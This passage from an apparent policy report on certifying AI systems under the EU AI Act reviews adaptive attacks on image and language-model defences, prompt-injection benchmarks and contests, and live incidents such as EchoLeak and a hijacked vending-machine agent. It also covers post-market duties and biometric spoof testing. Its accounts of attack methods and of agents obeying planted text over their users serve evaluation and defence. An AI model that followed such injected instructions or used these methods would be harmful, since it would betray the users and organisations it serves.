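Researchers responded by testing their defences adaptively. The share of defence papers with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested adaptively, and circumvented every one. The last two rows of the table come from this study. Against k-Winners Take All, they ran 100 attack steps, compared with its designers' 20 to 40, and averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each step. Another defence relied on so much randomness that it mislabelled even an unaltered image 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the model got it wrong.

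Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all 13 does not give a failure rate for defences in general. The attackers were also among the most experienced people in the field. How the original tests fell short is more useful to an assessor. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. A provider who does the same can truthfully write "adaptive attack" in its test report. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack.

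### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that a standard suite can do much of the work for one narrow kind of attack. Their suite, AutoAttack, removes three common causes of error:

- Testers used to choose how far each step of the attack moves. If the step was badly chosen, the attack stalled and the model looked robust. AutoAttack halves the step whenever progress stops.
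- When a model is extremely confident, rounding in the computer can turn the gradient into zero. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant changes no label, but can make the attack work again. One of AutoAttack's measures of progress does not depend on the scale of the scores.
- Many testers relied on a single attack. AutoAttack combines four, one of which needs no gradient and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of each image.

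AutoAttack has no settings for the tester to choose, so two laboratories should get nearly the same figure for the same model. Croce and Hein used it to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They offer AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

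*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking built on this suite. A May 2026 copy of the project's software page lists 76 models for the main test, which uses CIFAR-10 and allows changes of up to eight brightness steps per value. The leading model labels 93.68% of the images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack. A model from 2019 reaches 59.53% under attack. A model with ordinary training scores 94.78% without an attack and 0.00% under attack, so the suite clearly separates weak models from stronger ones.

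The 73.71% is an upper limit because a better attack could only lower it. A proof of the kind described earlier gives a lower limit, and for any one model the true figure lies between the two.

AutoAttack gives reliable figures partly because RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. A defence must have a usable gradient, must not use randomness and must not run an optimisation while classifying, unless it comes with a proof. Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke would not qualify. If the tumour-detection software compresses or cleans each scan before analysing it, a good AutoAttack score may only mean that this step hid the gradient. Like the proofs, AutoAttack covers only changes below a fixed size.

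*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark is too harsh. At the default strength, the changes to the images are so large that even a simple detector finds nearly all of them, which would stop most such attacks in practice. A weakness of this argument is that AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detectors. The digit classifier that caught 98.5% of attacks also faced attacks that were not designed to avoid detection, and it lost that advantage when Carlini and Wagner took the defence into account. The paper also found that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. A high score on hospital scans, which are much larger than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixel images, could therefore partly reflect a weaker attack.

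### Twelve defences for language models

Building a standard suite as strong as AutoAttack is much harder for language models because text has no equivalent of the eight-step limit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing of language models had become worse than testing of image models was a decade earlier. Designers mostly reran fixed lists of old attacks or used general-purpose attack programs with little computation.

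Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. For each defence the team chose from four methods:

- following gradients
- training a language model to attack through trial and error
- a search in which a language model proposes new versions of the most promising attempts
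- a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes

Most of the 12 defences failed in over 90% of cases. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of cases. Of two defences against jailbreaks, RPO failed in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100%. Data Sentinel, a detector whose designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, and StruQ, another model trained to ignore injected instructions, also failed in every case.

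The other seven defences protect AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and calendars. Nasr and colleagues tested them with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in the data an agent reads to make it take an unwanted action. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, with access to the system's responses, including the detectors' confidence scores. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded, for two underlying models.

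| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
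| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A provider could build on this model, add no defence and report a perfect score, although the adaptive search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. An assessor comparing eight products with these eight configurations would see identical fixed-attack results, while the adaptive attack's success rates range from 47% to 81%.

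The search rarely needed all the attempts it was allowed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, it took a median of 13 attempts in the scenarios where it succeeded, and PIGuard raised this to 46. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%. In a CV tool, a detector this strict might reject many honest applicants.

Knowledge of the defence helped the attacker but was not essential. MELON assumes that attackers don't know how its second run works. On Llama 3.3, a publicly available model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with that information.

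At least one human attacker succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search tried, whereas the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The defences look stronger when success is counted per submission. With one Gemini model, 11.1% of contest submissions worked without a defence and only 0.4% with MELON, so the defence made each attempt less likely to succeed. Yet competitors eventually beat every challenge, including two GPT-5 settings behind the Protect AI detector where the success rate rounds to 0.0%. As the earlier calculation on repeated attempts showed, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against many attempts.

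Nasr and colleagues usually gave the attacker a lot of information and deliberately did not restrict computing power, so their figures show whether someone can break a defence but not how often ordinary attackers will. They also left out "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL. In these systems, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so the attack would fail automatically in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that this design suits only some tasks and makes the agent less useful. The result therefore applies to defences that try to make a model ignore or recognise malicious text.

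### Later results and defences that held

Other teams have found the same gap, though it was not always as wide. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a team led by Qiusi Zhan bypassed eight defences against prompt injection in early 2025, with success rates above 50% against each. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. With a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. With a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again looked best on the fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks against them succeeded up to 50% of the time. These attackers were less successful than those of Nasr and colleagues, which suggests that the size of the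 gap depends heavily on how much effort goes into the attack.

The newest study shows how much the result also depends on the attacker's own model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that the early fixed attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. They also report that attacks people devised in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Someone relying on those tests might think that developers had solved prompt injection.

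Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents test injected texts, see how the target responds, and share notes and their best attempts. Together they can make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. An attack counts as successful if the target takes an action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health reading while booking a tutor. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted.

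| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

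Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, resisted every attempt by the three weaker Gemini attackers, but it failed in about a third of the scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself with the full budget. A tester with only the weaker models would have reported a perfect score, even though the test was adaptive. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 76% of scenarios against the weakest attacker and in 34% against the strongest.

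Attackers also learn from one scenario to the next. In one experiment, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no prepared list of strategies, and Gemini resisted in 35% of the scenarios. When the attacking agents could record what worked and reuse it in later scenarios, the figure fell to 5%. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Argon, letting the attacker see Argon's reasoning lowered Argon's resistance from 100% to 92%.

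Kurakin and colleagues tested their employer's models with the safety filters and other outside defences switched off, so the table covers only the models, not finished products. They also ran a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini model in the table, with Google's outside defences on. Their method succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with at most 25 attempts at each, and an existing public attack program succeeded in 2 of 80. The smaller test used different scenarios and a different attacker, so its results are not directly comparable with the table, but they fit the view that several layers of defence make an attack harder. The study covers no model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

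Some defences have held so far, and in most of them the deciding step lies outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with an AI attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets. The attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such filtering is easy if the secret has a recognisable form. The CV tool's output has no such marker, because an unfairly high rank looks the same as a deserved one.

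Plan-then-execute systems and other defences that restrict an agent's actions may be similarly hard to bypass with persuasive text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing them, in which the attacker knows the defence's rules and tries, among other things, to persuade the user to approve a harmful action. The paper leaves the outcome open. If the defences withstand a strong attack of this kind, that would be evidence that they are better than earlier ones. If they fail, their low reported attack success rates would have been as misleading as those of the earlier defences. The protocol also measures how often the system asks the user for approval, because users who are asked constantly will get used to clicking yes.

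### Other ways a test score misleads

A provider can tune its system to a known suite, sometimes without meaning to. Many designers of the language-model defences used examples of known attacks in training, and Nasr and colleagues warn that the public collections are so small that a model can learn the examples instead of the general pattern. Similarly, on *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others with different tasks and attacks. Croce and colleagues see the same danger in their own ranking, so they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and want to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. If every provider of a CV tool knows which 300 manipulated CVs the assessor will use, a pass will soon show only that the provider has prepared for those 300.

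Automated judges can misgrade attacks. In large tests, a program or another language model usually decides whether an attack succeeded, and an attacker that optimises for the judge's score may raise it without doing anything harmful. During the tests of StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat one phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. AgentDojo's automatic grading also failed in some cases during the contest, so human judges had to decide appeals.

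Strict criteria for a successful attack can make a system look safer than it is. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the target chooses the intended action and gets almost every detail right. In one of their examples, the target takes the attacker's action with one wrong number, a resting heart rate of 70 instead of 64. It scores 0.82 out of 1, which counts as a failed attack even though the attacker had taken control of the model.

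A model may also resist an attack because the test looks like a test. Many benchmarks use openly malicious goals, such as stealing a password, and a model can refuse these because it recognises theft, even if it would follow a planted instruction that looked harmless. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals to separate resistance to planted instructions from the ability to recognise malicious requests. In hiring, the attacker's goal is never openly malicious, since "rank this candidate highly" is something an employer might say. A more capable model could recognise the evaluation itself, for example because the scenarios reuse the same invented names, and behave more carefully than in normal use. An assessor could check for this by rewriting some scenarios with realistic details and comparing the results.

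### The case for fixed suites

One advantage of fixed suites for certification is that they are repeatable, so a provider who disagrees with an assessor can have another laboratory check the result. The results of adaptive tests depend on who carries them out. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, three people attempted the same 29 scenarios with clearly different success. The designers of 13 image defences mostly tested adaptively but still missed attacks that Tramèr and colleagues found. A provider who wants a good result could therefore hire a weak team and correctly report that the team failed to break the system.

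Fixed tests also take less time. Croce and colleagues defend their standard suite on the grounds that adaptive tests are slow and, by definition, not standardised. They argue that a standard suite can estimate robustness accurately in most cases, as long as the defences meet their three conditions. The evidence largely supports this claim for small changes to images, but not for language models, where nobody has found comparable conditions or a fixed suite that stays informative for more than a year or so.

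Fixed suites catch weak systems. AgentDojo's attack template succeeded in 30% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and in 35% against Llama 3.3. A provider who had done no testing would have learned from these results that its system was vulnerable. Because the attacks stay the same, a suite can also show whether an update has made a system more vulnerable to them.

A fixed suite is the more realistic test for some attackers. The research attackers described here could make hundreds of attempts and see the result of each. The typical job applicant sends one CV and gets no score back, so a suite of copied tricks, including hidden skill lists, represents them fairly well. It is a poor test for an applicant who lets an AI agent try out versions of the CV on a similar model overnight.

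### What an assessor may conclude from a pass

Suppose the CV tool's provider reports that none of 300 published attacks changed the shortlist. The assessor may conclude that these attacks did not work on the tested version with the tested settings, and that the tool is not among the weakest. A successful attack would be much stronger evidence, because an attacker would need no skill to repeat it.

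The assessor cannot conclude that attackers will succeed less than 1% of the time, because in the experiments with agents, a success rate of 0% on the fixed attack corresponded to rates of 47% to 89% under the adaptive search. The assessor also cannot say that the tool is safer than a rival with the same score. A high score does not prove that the provider's extra defence works unless the test also covered the tool without that defence.

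Passing an adaptive test supports a stronger conclusion than passing a fixed one, but only about the attackers who took part. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is fail to prove that the defence is broken. The strength of this evidence depends on what the testers knew, how many attempts they made, which model they used to attack, and whether they began after the provider had finished the defence. The draft standard prEN 18282 appears to require providers to state what the testers knew.

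Any such result also becomes weaker evidence over time, even if the provider never changes the system. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a single newer attacking model cut a target's resistance by more than half.

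## Attacks on systems open to the public or in use

In public attack competitions, hundreds or thousands of people try to break the same AI models for prize money. They resemble the attackers a released product faces more than a research team does, and a few documented attacks on live products are even closer to those conditions. Every model in the two large competitions described here failed at least some of the time, although the strongest recent ones fail much less often. The AI Act requires providers to monitor for such failures, but a new attack does not by itself reopen a conformity assessment.

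### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs the Arena, a website that hosts these contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the one held in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several developers. Participants attacked AI agents in simulated jobs. In one scenario, they tried to make an agent working as a medical clerk hand over another patient's records. All 22 models failed repeatedly in all 44 scenarios.

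A successor contest in late 2025 tested only indirect prompt injection and set attackers a harder goal. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The success rates by model for the earlier contest come from Gray Swan.

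| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate, most and least resistant model | 1.47% and 6.49% | 0.5% and 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the later contest, failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios of the main rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. Opus 4.5 did better than any model in the spring, but attackers made about 21,000 attempts per model, compared with about 82,000 in the spring. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, so a longer contest would probably have produced more.

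In the spring contest, direct attacks through the chat window succeeded 5.7% of the time, averaged over the scenarios, and indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time. This gap is the more relevant result for the CV tool, because an applicant who hides text in a CV is attacking indirectly.

Information on how quickly each model first failed is less complete. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports figures from Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, for the Arena's first contest, in September 2024. Open models from Chinese laboratories often failed within minutes, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but usually failed within about a day. Fredrikson was speaking from memory, his company sells such tests, and developers have since replaced the chatbots involved.

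The spring 2025 study measured how many attempts an attacker needs by running a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attempts most failed in nearly all. Two models that had not been in the contest were also vulnerable. Because every attack had already worked on some model, the figures show how quickly an attacker can reuse known attacks, not how long it takes to invent one.

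### Whether attacks carry over between models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. Whether an attack worked on another model depended mostly on the strength of the model it had first broken. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time.

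An assessor can check which model the test attacks were developed on. If the CV tool's provider tests a stronger model with attacks developed on a weak one, a clean result was likely from the start. Attacks that have beaten the most resistant models make a harder test, and a provider can obtain some existing ones. However, the contest's organisers publish only a small part of their collection, 95 attacks on Qwen. These failed on every closed model, so they are the least useful for a harder test.

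Some attacks need hardly any adaptation. One template, which tells the model it is inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. Another group of attacks, which open with harmless text such as a job application and then switch to a malicious command, also worked on nine models, in three scenarios.

Repeating an attack on the same model does not always work either. For the Claude and GPT models, a rerun succeeded at least half the time. An assessor who checks a provider's claimed fix by running the old attack once could therefore pass a system that is still vulnerable. If the attack works half the time, five reruns reduce the chance of this error to about 3%.

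### Volunteers and real attackers

The spring contest paid about $2.80 per success on average. The participants ranked second to tenth each earned between about $2,500 and $9,300, according to Gray Swan's results. There were also prizes for speed and for being the first to break a model. These rules reward collecting many easy successes, whereas a real attacker usually wants one particular success. For example, an applicant for a well-paid job gains nothing from breaking 22 models, but might spend a month on the one the employer uses.

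Contest participants also know more than most real attackers. In the late 2025 contest, they saw the conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. They also saw the agent's reply and could try again without legal risk. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. This is reasonable when considering what attackers know, but less so when considering their effort, because someone who expects to steal a large sum can outspend every participant.

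Attackers also differ in skill, and a small number of people produced much of the result in the late 2025 contest. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of near-identical attacks, and four of those groups each came from a single person. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the newest models, since agents take more technical knowledge to set up and attack than chatbots did. A model could therefore look more resistant from one contest to the next partly because the attackers changed.

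Automated attackers may already be better than volunteers at finding prompt injections. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red for this task, and it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the Dziemian contest, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Human participants succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Both figures come from OpenAI, which has not released GPT-Red. If the comparison is even roughly right, a product that survived a contest among volunteers has not faced the strongest attack available.

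Gray Swan has repeated the contest through 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter and in April, June, July and August. The newest round, with $300,000 in prizes, ran until 2 November and targeted agents as companies deploy them. Its results do not seem to be public yet, but they should be more useful to an assessor than those of the earlier rounds, most of which tested models in simulated environments.

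### Attacks on products in use

In 2025, a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents, leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found this indirect prompt injection vulnerability, named it EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

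A pre-release test could have covered part of this attack, since planting instructions in an email is a standard test. But Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions, and the researchers' wording got past it. A fixed test suite would probably have shown only that the filter worked on familiar wording. The data then leaked through the surrounding software's handling of links and images, which a test of the language model alone would have missed. Finding the whole chain took someone who could attack the complete product and change approach after each failure.

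OpenAI found the second case itself, with GPT-Red. An AI agent built by Andon Labs manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red succeeded in everything it tried against the real machine. It got the agent to sell one product for $0.50, the lowest price allowed, to offer an expensive new product for the same price, and to cancel someone else's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were still being tested in July 2026. A pre-release test would have been enough to find these flaws, since the attack was developed in a simulation, but only if the provider had an attacker as capable as GPT-Red.

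Neither attack fooled a camera or an image classifier. There seems to be no equally well-documented attack since 2025 on image software in use, such as the hospital's tumour detector. The closest evidence comes from the late 2025 contest, where some agents read screenshots and operated a mouse. In that setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of attack attempts, nearly double its rate in scenarios with ordinary software tools. But the attackers planted text in adverts and sidebars and did not alter pixels, so the result has little bearing on a manipulated scan.

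Live systems sometimes withstand attack. Willison (2026), a software developer, comments on a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to trick one person's AI assistant failed. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attackers of that kind is below about 0.05%. Willison warns that a more sophisticated attacker could still succeed, and he advises against using such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

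### How long a tested defence lasts

Old attacks work less often as developers train new models against them. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) hand-wrote web-task templates for attack types with published success rates of 42% to 98%. None of 140 multi-step attacks worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the success rate was below 2.6% with 95% confidence. Many of the published rates came from models that developers had already retired.

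The same two models did badly when Saban hid instructions in the add-on "skills" that coding agents load, with up to 100% of attacks succeeding. He concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for web browsing, where attackers concentrate. If this is right, a provider cannot rely on a good browsing score when it uses the same model to read CVs.

OpenAI also reports large gains against attacks its developers know about. An attack that imitates the model's own reasoning fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, the company says, Sol fails one-sixth as often as its best model of four months earlier. Yet *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the benchmark in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, where attackers with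 15 attempts beat Sol 20.0% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, 20.8% of the time.

The two companies compete and ran different tests, so neither figure disproves the other. One explanation is that OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, which only partly protects them against attacks from elsewhere. If so, the developer's own retest gives an assessor weaker evidence than an outside test that an update made a product safer.

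Changing the model can also make a product worse. In the same results, the two other variants of GPT-5.6 failed 30.4% and 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, and Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time. A provider that moved its CV tool from Sol to the weakest variant would more than double the failure rate within the same product generation. Across the market, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a wider range of failure rates within 15 attacks, from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model.

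Even the best of these figures depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Argon failed in about a third of scenarios when a copy of itself had up to 320 attempts to attack it. The scenarios differ, so this doesn't contradict the 2.3% result, but a provider who quotes only 2.3% is reporting how the system holds up at the start of a persistent attack.

It is harder to establish whether updates reopen weaknesses that an earlier version had closed, because most retests compare different models at one moment and do not follow one product through its updates. The data behind the 2.3% could eventually help, because the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests each new release with private questions and attacks from Gray Swan's contests. But the tracker covers models, so a provider would still have to rerun old attacks on its own product after every update.

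### What the Act requires after release

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use and checking whether it still meets the Act's requirements. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The data can come from customers or other sources, so a provider can hardly ignore a published attack on its product.

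Article 73 covers serious incidents, which the provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with shorter ones for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
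- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Most successful attacks on the CV tool would fall outside this list. It is unjust if a cheat takes an honest applicant's place on the shortlist, but it is doubtful that this breaches a law on fundamental rights. It would be different if the hidden text made the tool reject applicants of a particular origin. A missed tumour would be serious harm to health, but for medical devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and other incidents go through the medical device reporting system. If a researcher demonstrates an attack without harming anyone, no report is required.

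Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change to the system that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If someone in 2028 publishes a sentence that puts any CV at the top of a CV-screening tool's list, Article 43(4) does not apply, because the tool itself has not changed. The assessment remains formally valid, although its conclusion about resistance may now be wrong.

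A new attack can oblige a provider to act even if the system itself has not changed. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle, and Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think its system no longer complies to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. But the provider first judges whether the attack has brought the system's cybersecurity below the appropriate level. No notified body will review that judgement for the CV tool, whereas the distress-scoring software would at least face periodic audits.

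Repairing the tool may require more formal work than leaving it alone. The definition of a substantial modification covers changes that affect compliance, including improvements. A provider that replaces the ranking model in response to the attack might therefore need a new assessment, but would not need one if it kept the old model and argued that it was still adequate. The provider can avoid much of this work by describing likely repairs, such as updates to the filter for hidden text, in the original file, because changes planned there don't count as substantial modifications.

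Under that solution, if the original file announces that the provider will replace the language model from time to time, a switch from one GPT-5.6 variant to another might count as planned even though the attack success rate could double. It would be sensible to count a replacement as planned only if the file also specifies the attack tests that the new model must pass. The Act's definition allows this reading but does not require it. No authority has had to settle the point, because the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

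### What field records leave out

Successful attackers try not to leave traces. The late 2025 contest required participants to conceal their attacks, and they still succeeded thousands of times. Users see an agent's final answer and rarely read the long log of what it did. In hiring, the attack harms a rejected applicant, who sees neither the log nor the rival's CV. So monitoring that depends on complaints will miss most of these attacks.

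Companies also have little reason to publish the attacks they find. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes on models without their safeguards, and the participants sign nondisclosure agreements. VentureBeat's *anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* finds that the leading developers report different injection tests, which makes the developers hard to compare. Incident reports under Article 73 will not provide the missing information, because few attacks meet the definition of a serious incident.

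Another difficulty is that the total number of cases is usually unknown, so it is impossible to calculate how often attacks occur or succeed. EchoLeak shows that an attack on Copilot was possible, but not how many emails carried such instructions or how often they worked. The hireEZ data are unusual because Zhang and colleagues knew how many CVs they had searched for hidden text, but they measured only attempts, not how many applicants gained a place this way. A contest has a known total, but its attackers chose their targets and repeated their favourite methods, so its rates cannot be used to estimate the rate among ordinary applicants.

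Security researchers also focus on famous products, because breaking Copilot or ChatGPT earns them money and reputation. Microsoft or OpenAI can usually repair a fault within weeks. A CV tool from a small supplier may have the same weakness for years without anyone looking for it, and its provider can truthfully report that it knows of no incidents. An assessor should give that statement little weight unless the provider can also show how many CVs it checked for hidden text and what it found.

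## How existing security and safety certificates have worked

Long before the AI Act, assessors certified products that people deliberately attack. Laboratories try to fool face and fingerprint readers with fakes, and smart card evaluators rate each successful attack by the effort and resources the attacker needed. Both practices produce more definite results than the AI certification schemes of the past few years, mainly because they describe the attacker. In a well-documented failure of safety certification, a German notified body kept certifying French breast implants for years after the manufacturer began filling them with unauthorised silicone, and courts are still deciding what it owes the patients.

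### Testing face and fingerprint readers with fakes

If a bank's app opens accounts by comparing a customer's selfie with their passport photo, a thief could try to fool it by holding a photo of the victim up to the camera, playing a video of them or wearing a mask. Engineers call this a presentation attack, because the attacker presents a fake to the sensor. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, first published in 2017, sets out how to test whether a system detects such fakes and how to report the result.

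The standard uses two main error rates. The attack error rate (APCER) is the share of attempts with one type of fake that the detector accepts as genuine. The genuine-user error rate (BPCER) is the share of real customers whom the detector rejects as fakes. A laboratory has to report both, since a detector that rejected everybody would have an attack error rate of zero.

Reporting by type of fake matters most for comparison with AI testing. A laboratory groups the fakes by how it made them and gives a separate attack error rate for each group. Suppose it makes 150 attempts with each of five types, and the detector stops all of them except 30 attempts with a silicone mask. The average error rate is 4%, but the rate for masks is 20%. The separate rate is important because an attacker who learns that masks work will use them instead of photos. The provider of the CV-screening tool could likewise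 report separate rates for hidden instructions, hidden skill lists and tiny visible text, since a single success rate over 300 manipulated CVs would hide the differences between them.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 contains no pass mark, so laboratories and industry bodies set their own, along with levels based on the attacker's effort. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for signing in without passwords, has three levels. At level A, someone without special skills makes a fake, such as a printed photo, in less than a day with ordinary equipment. Level B allows up to about a week and some practice, and level C covers experts with special equipment. Its certification tests use levels A and B. The American laboratory iBeta, whose reports many vendors quote, gives its testers roughly eight hours and $30 of materials per type of fake at its first level, and several days and about $300 at its second.

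The pass marks differ widely. The FIDO Alliance's first requirements accepted a product even if a type of fake got through in up to 20% of attempts, while iBeta's first level tolerates no successes. A buyer therefore can't learn the level or the pass mark from the phrase "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" in a sales brochure. The statistical limit described earlier also applies to a clean result. After 150 failed attempts with one type of mask, the 95% upper limit on that type's success rate is about 2%, and it is higher if the laboratory reused the same few masks.

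Attackers also got around the test with injection attacks, in which they bypass the camera and feed a prepared video directly into the app, often through a virtual camera or a program that imitates a phone. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* reports that many vendors of identity checks have seen more of these attacks, and that laboratories had no common method for testing against them. A product could do very well in tests against masks and still accept an injected deepfake, because those tests covered only what was shown to the camera.

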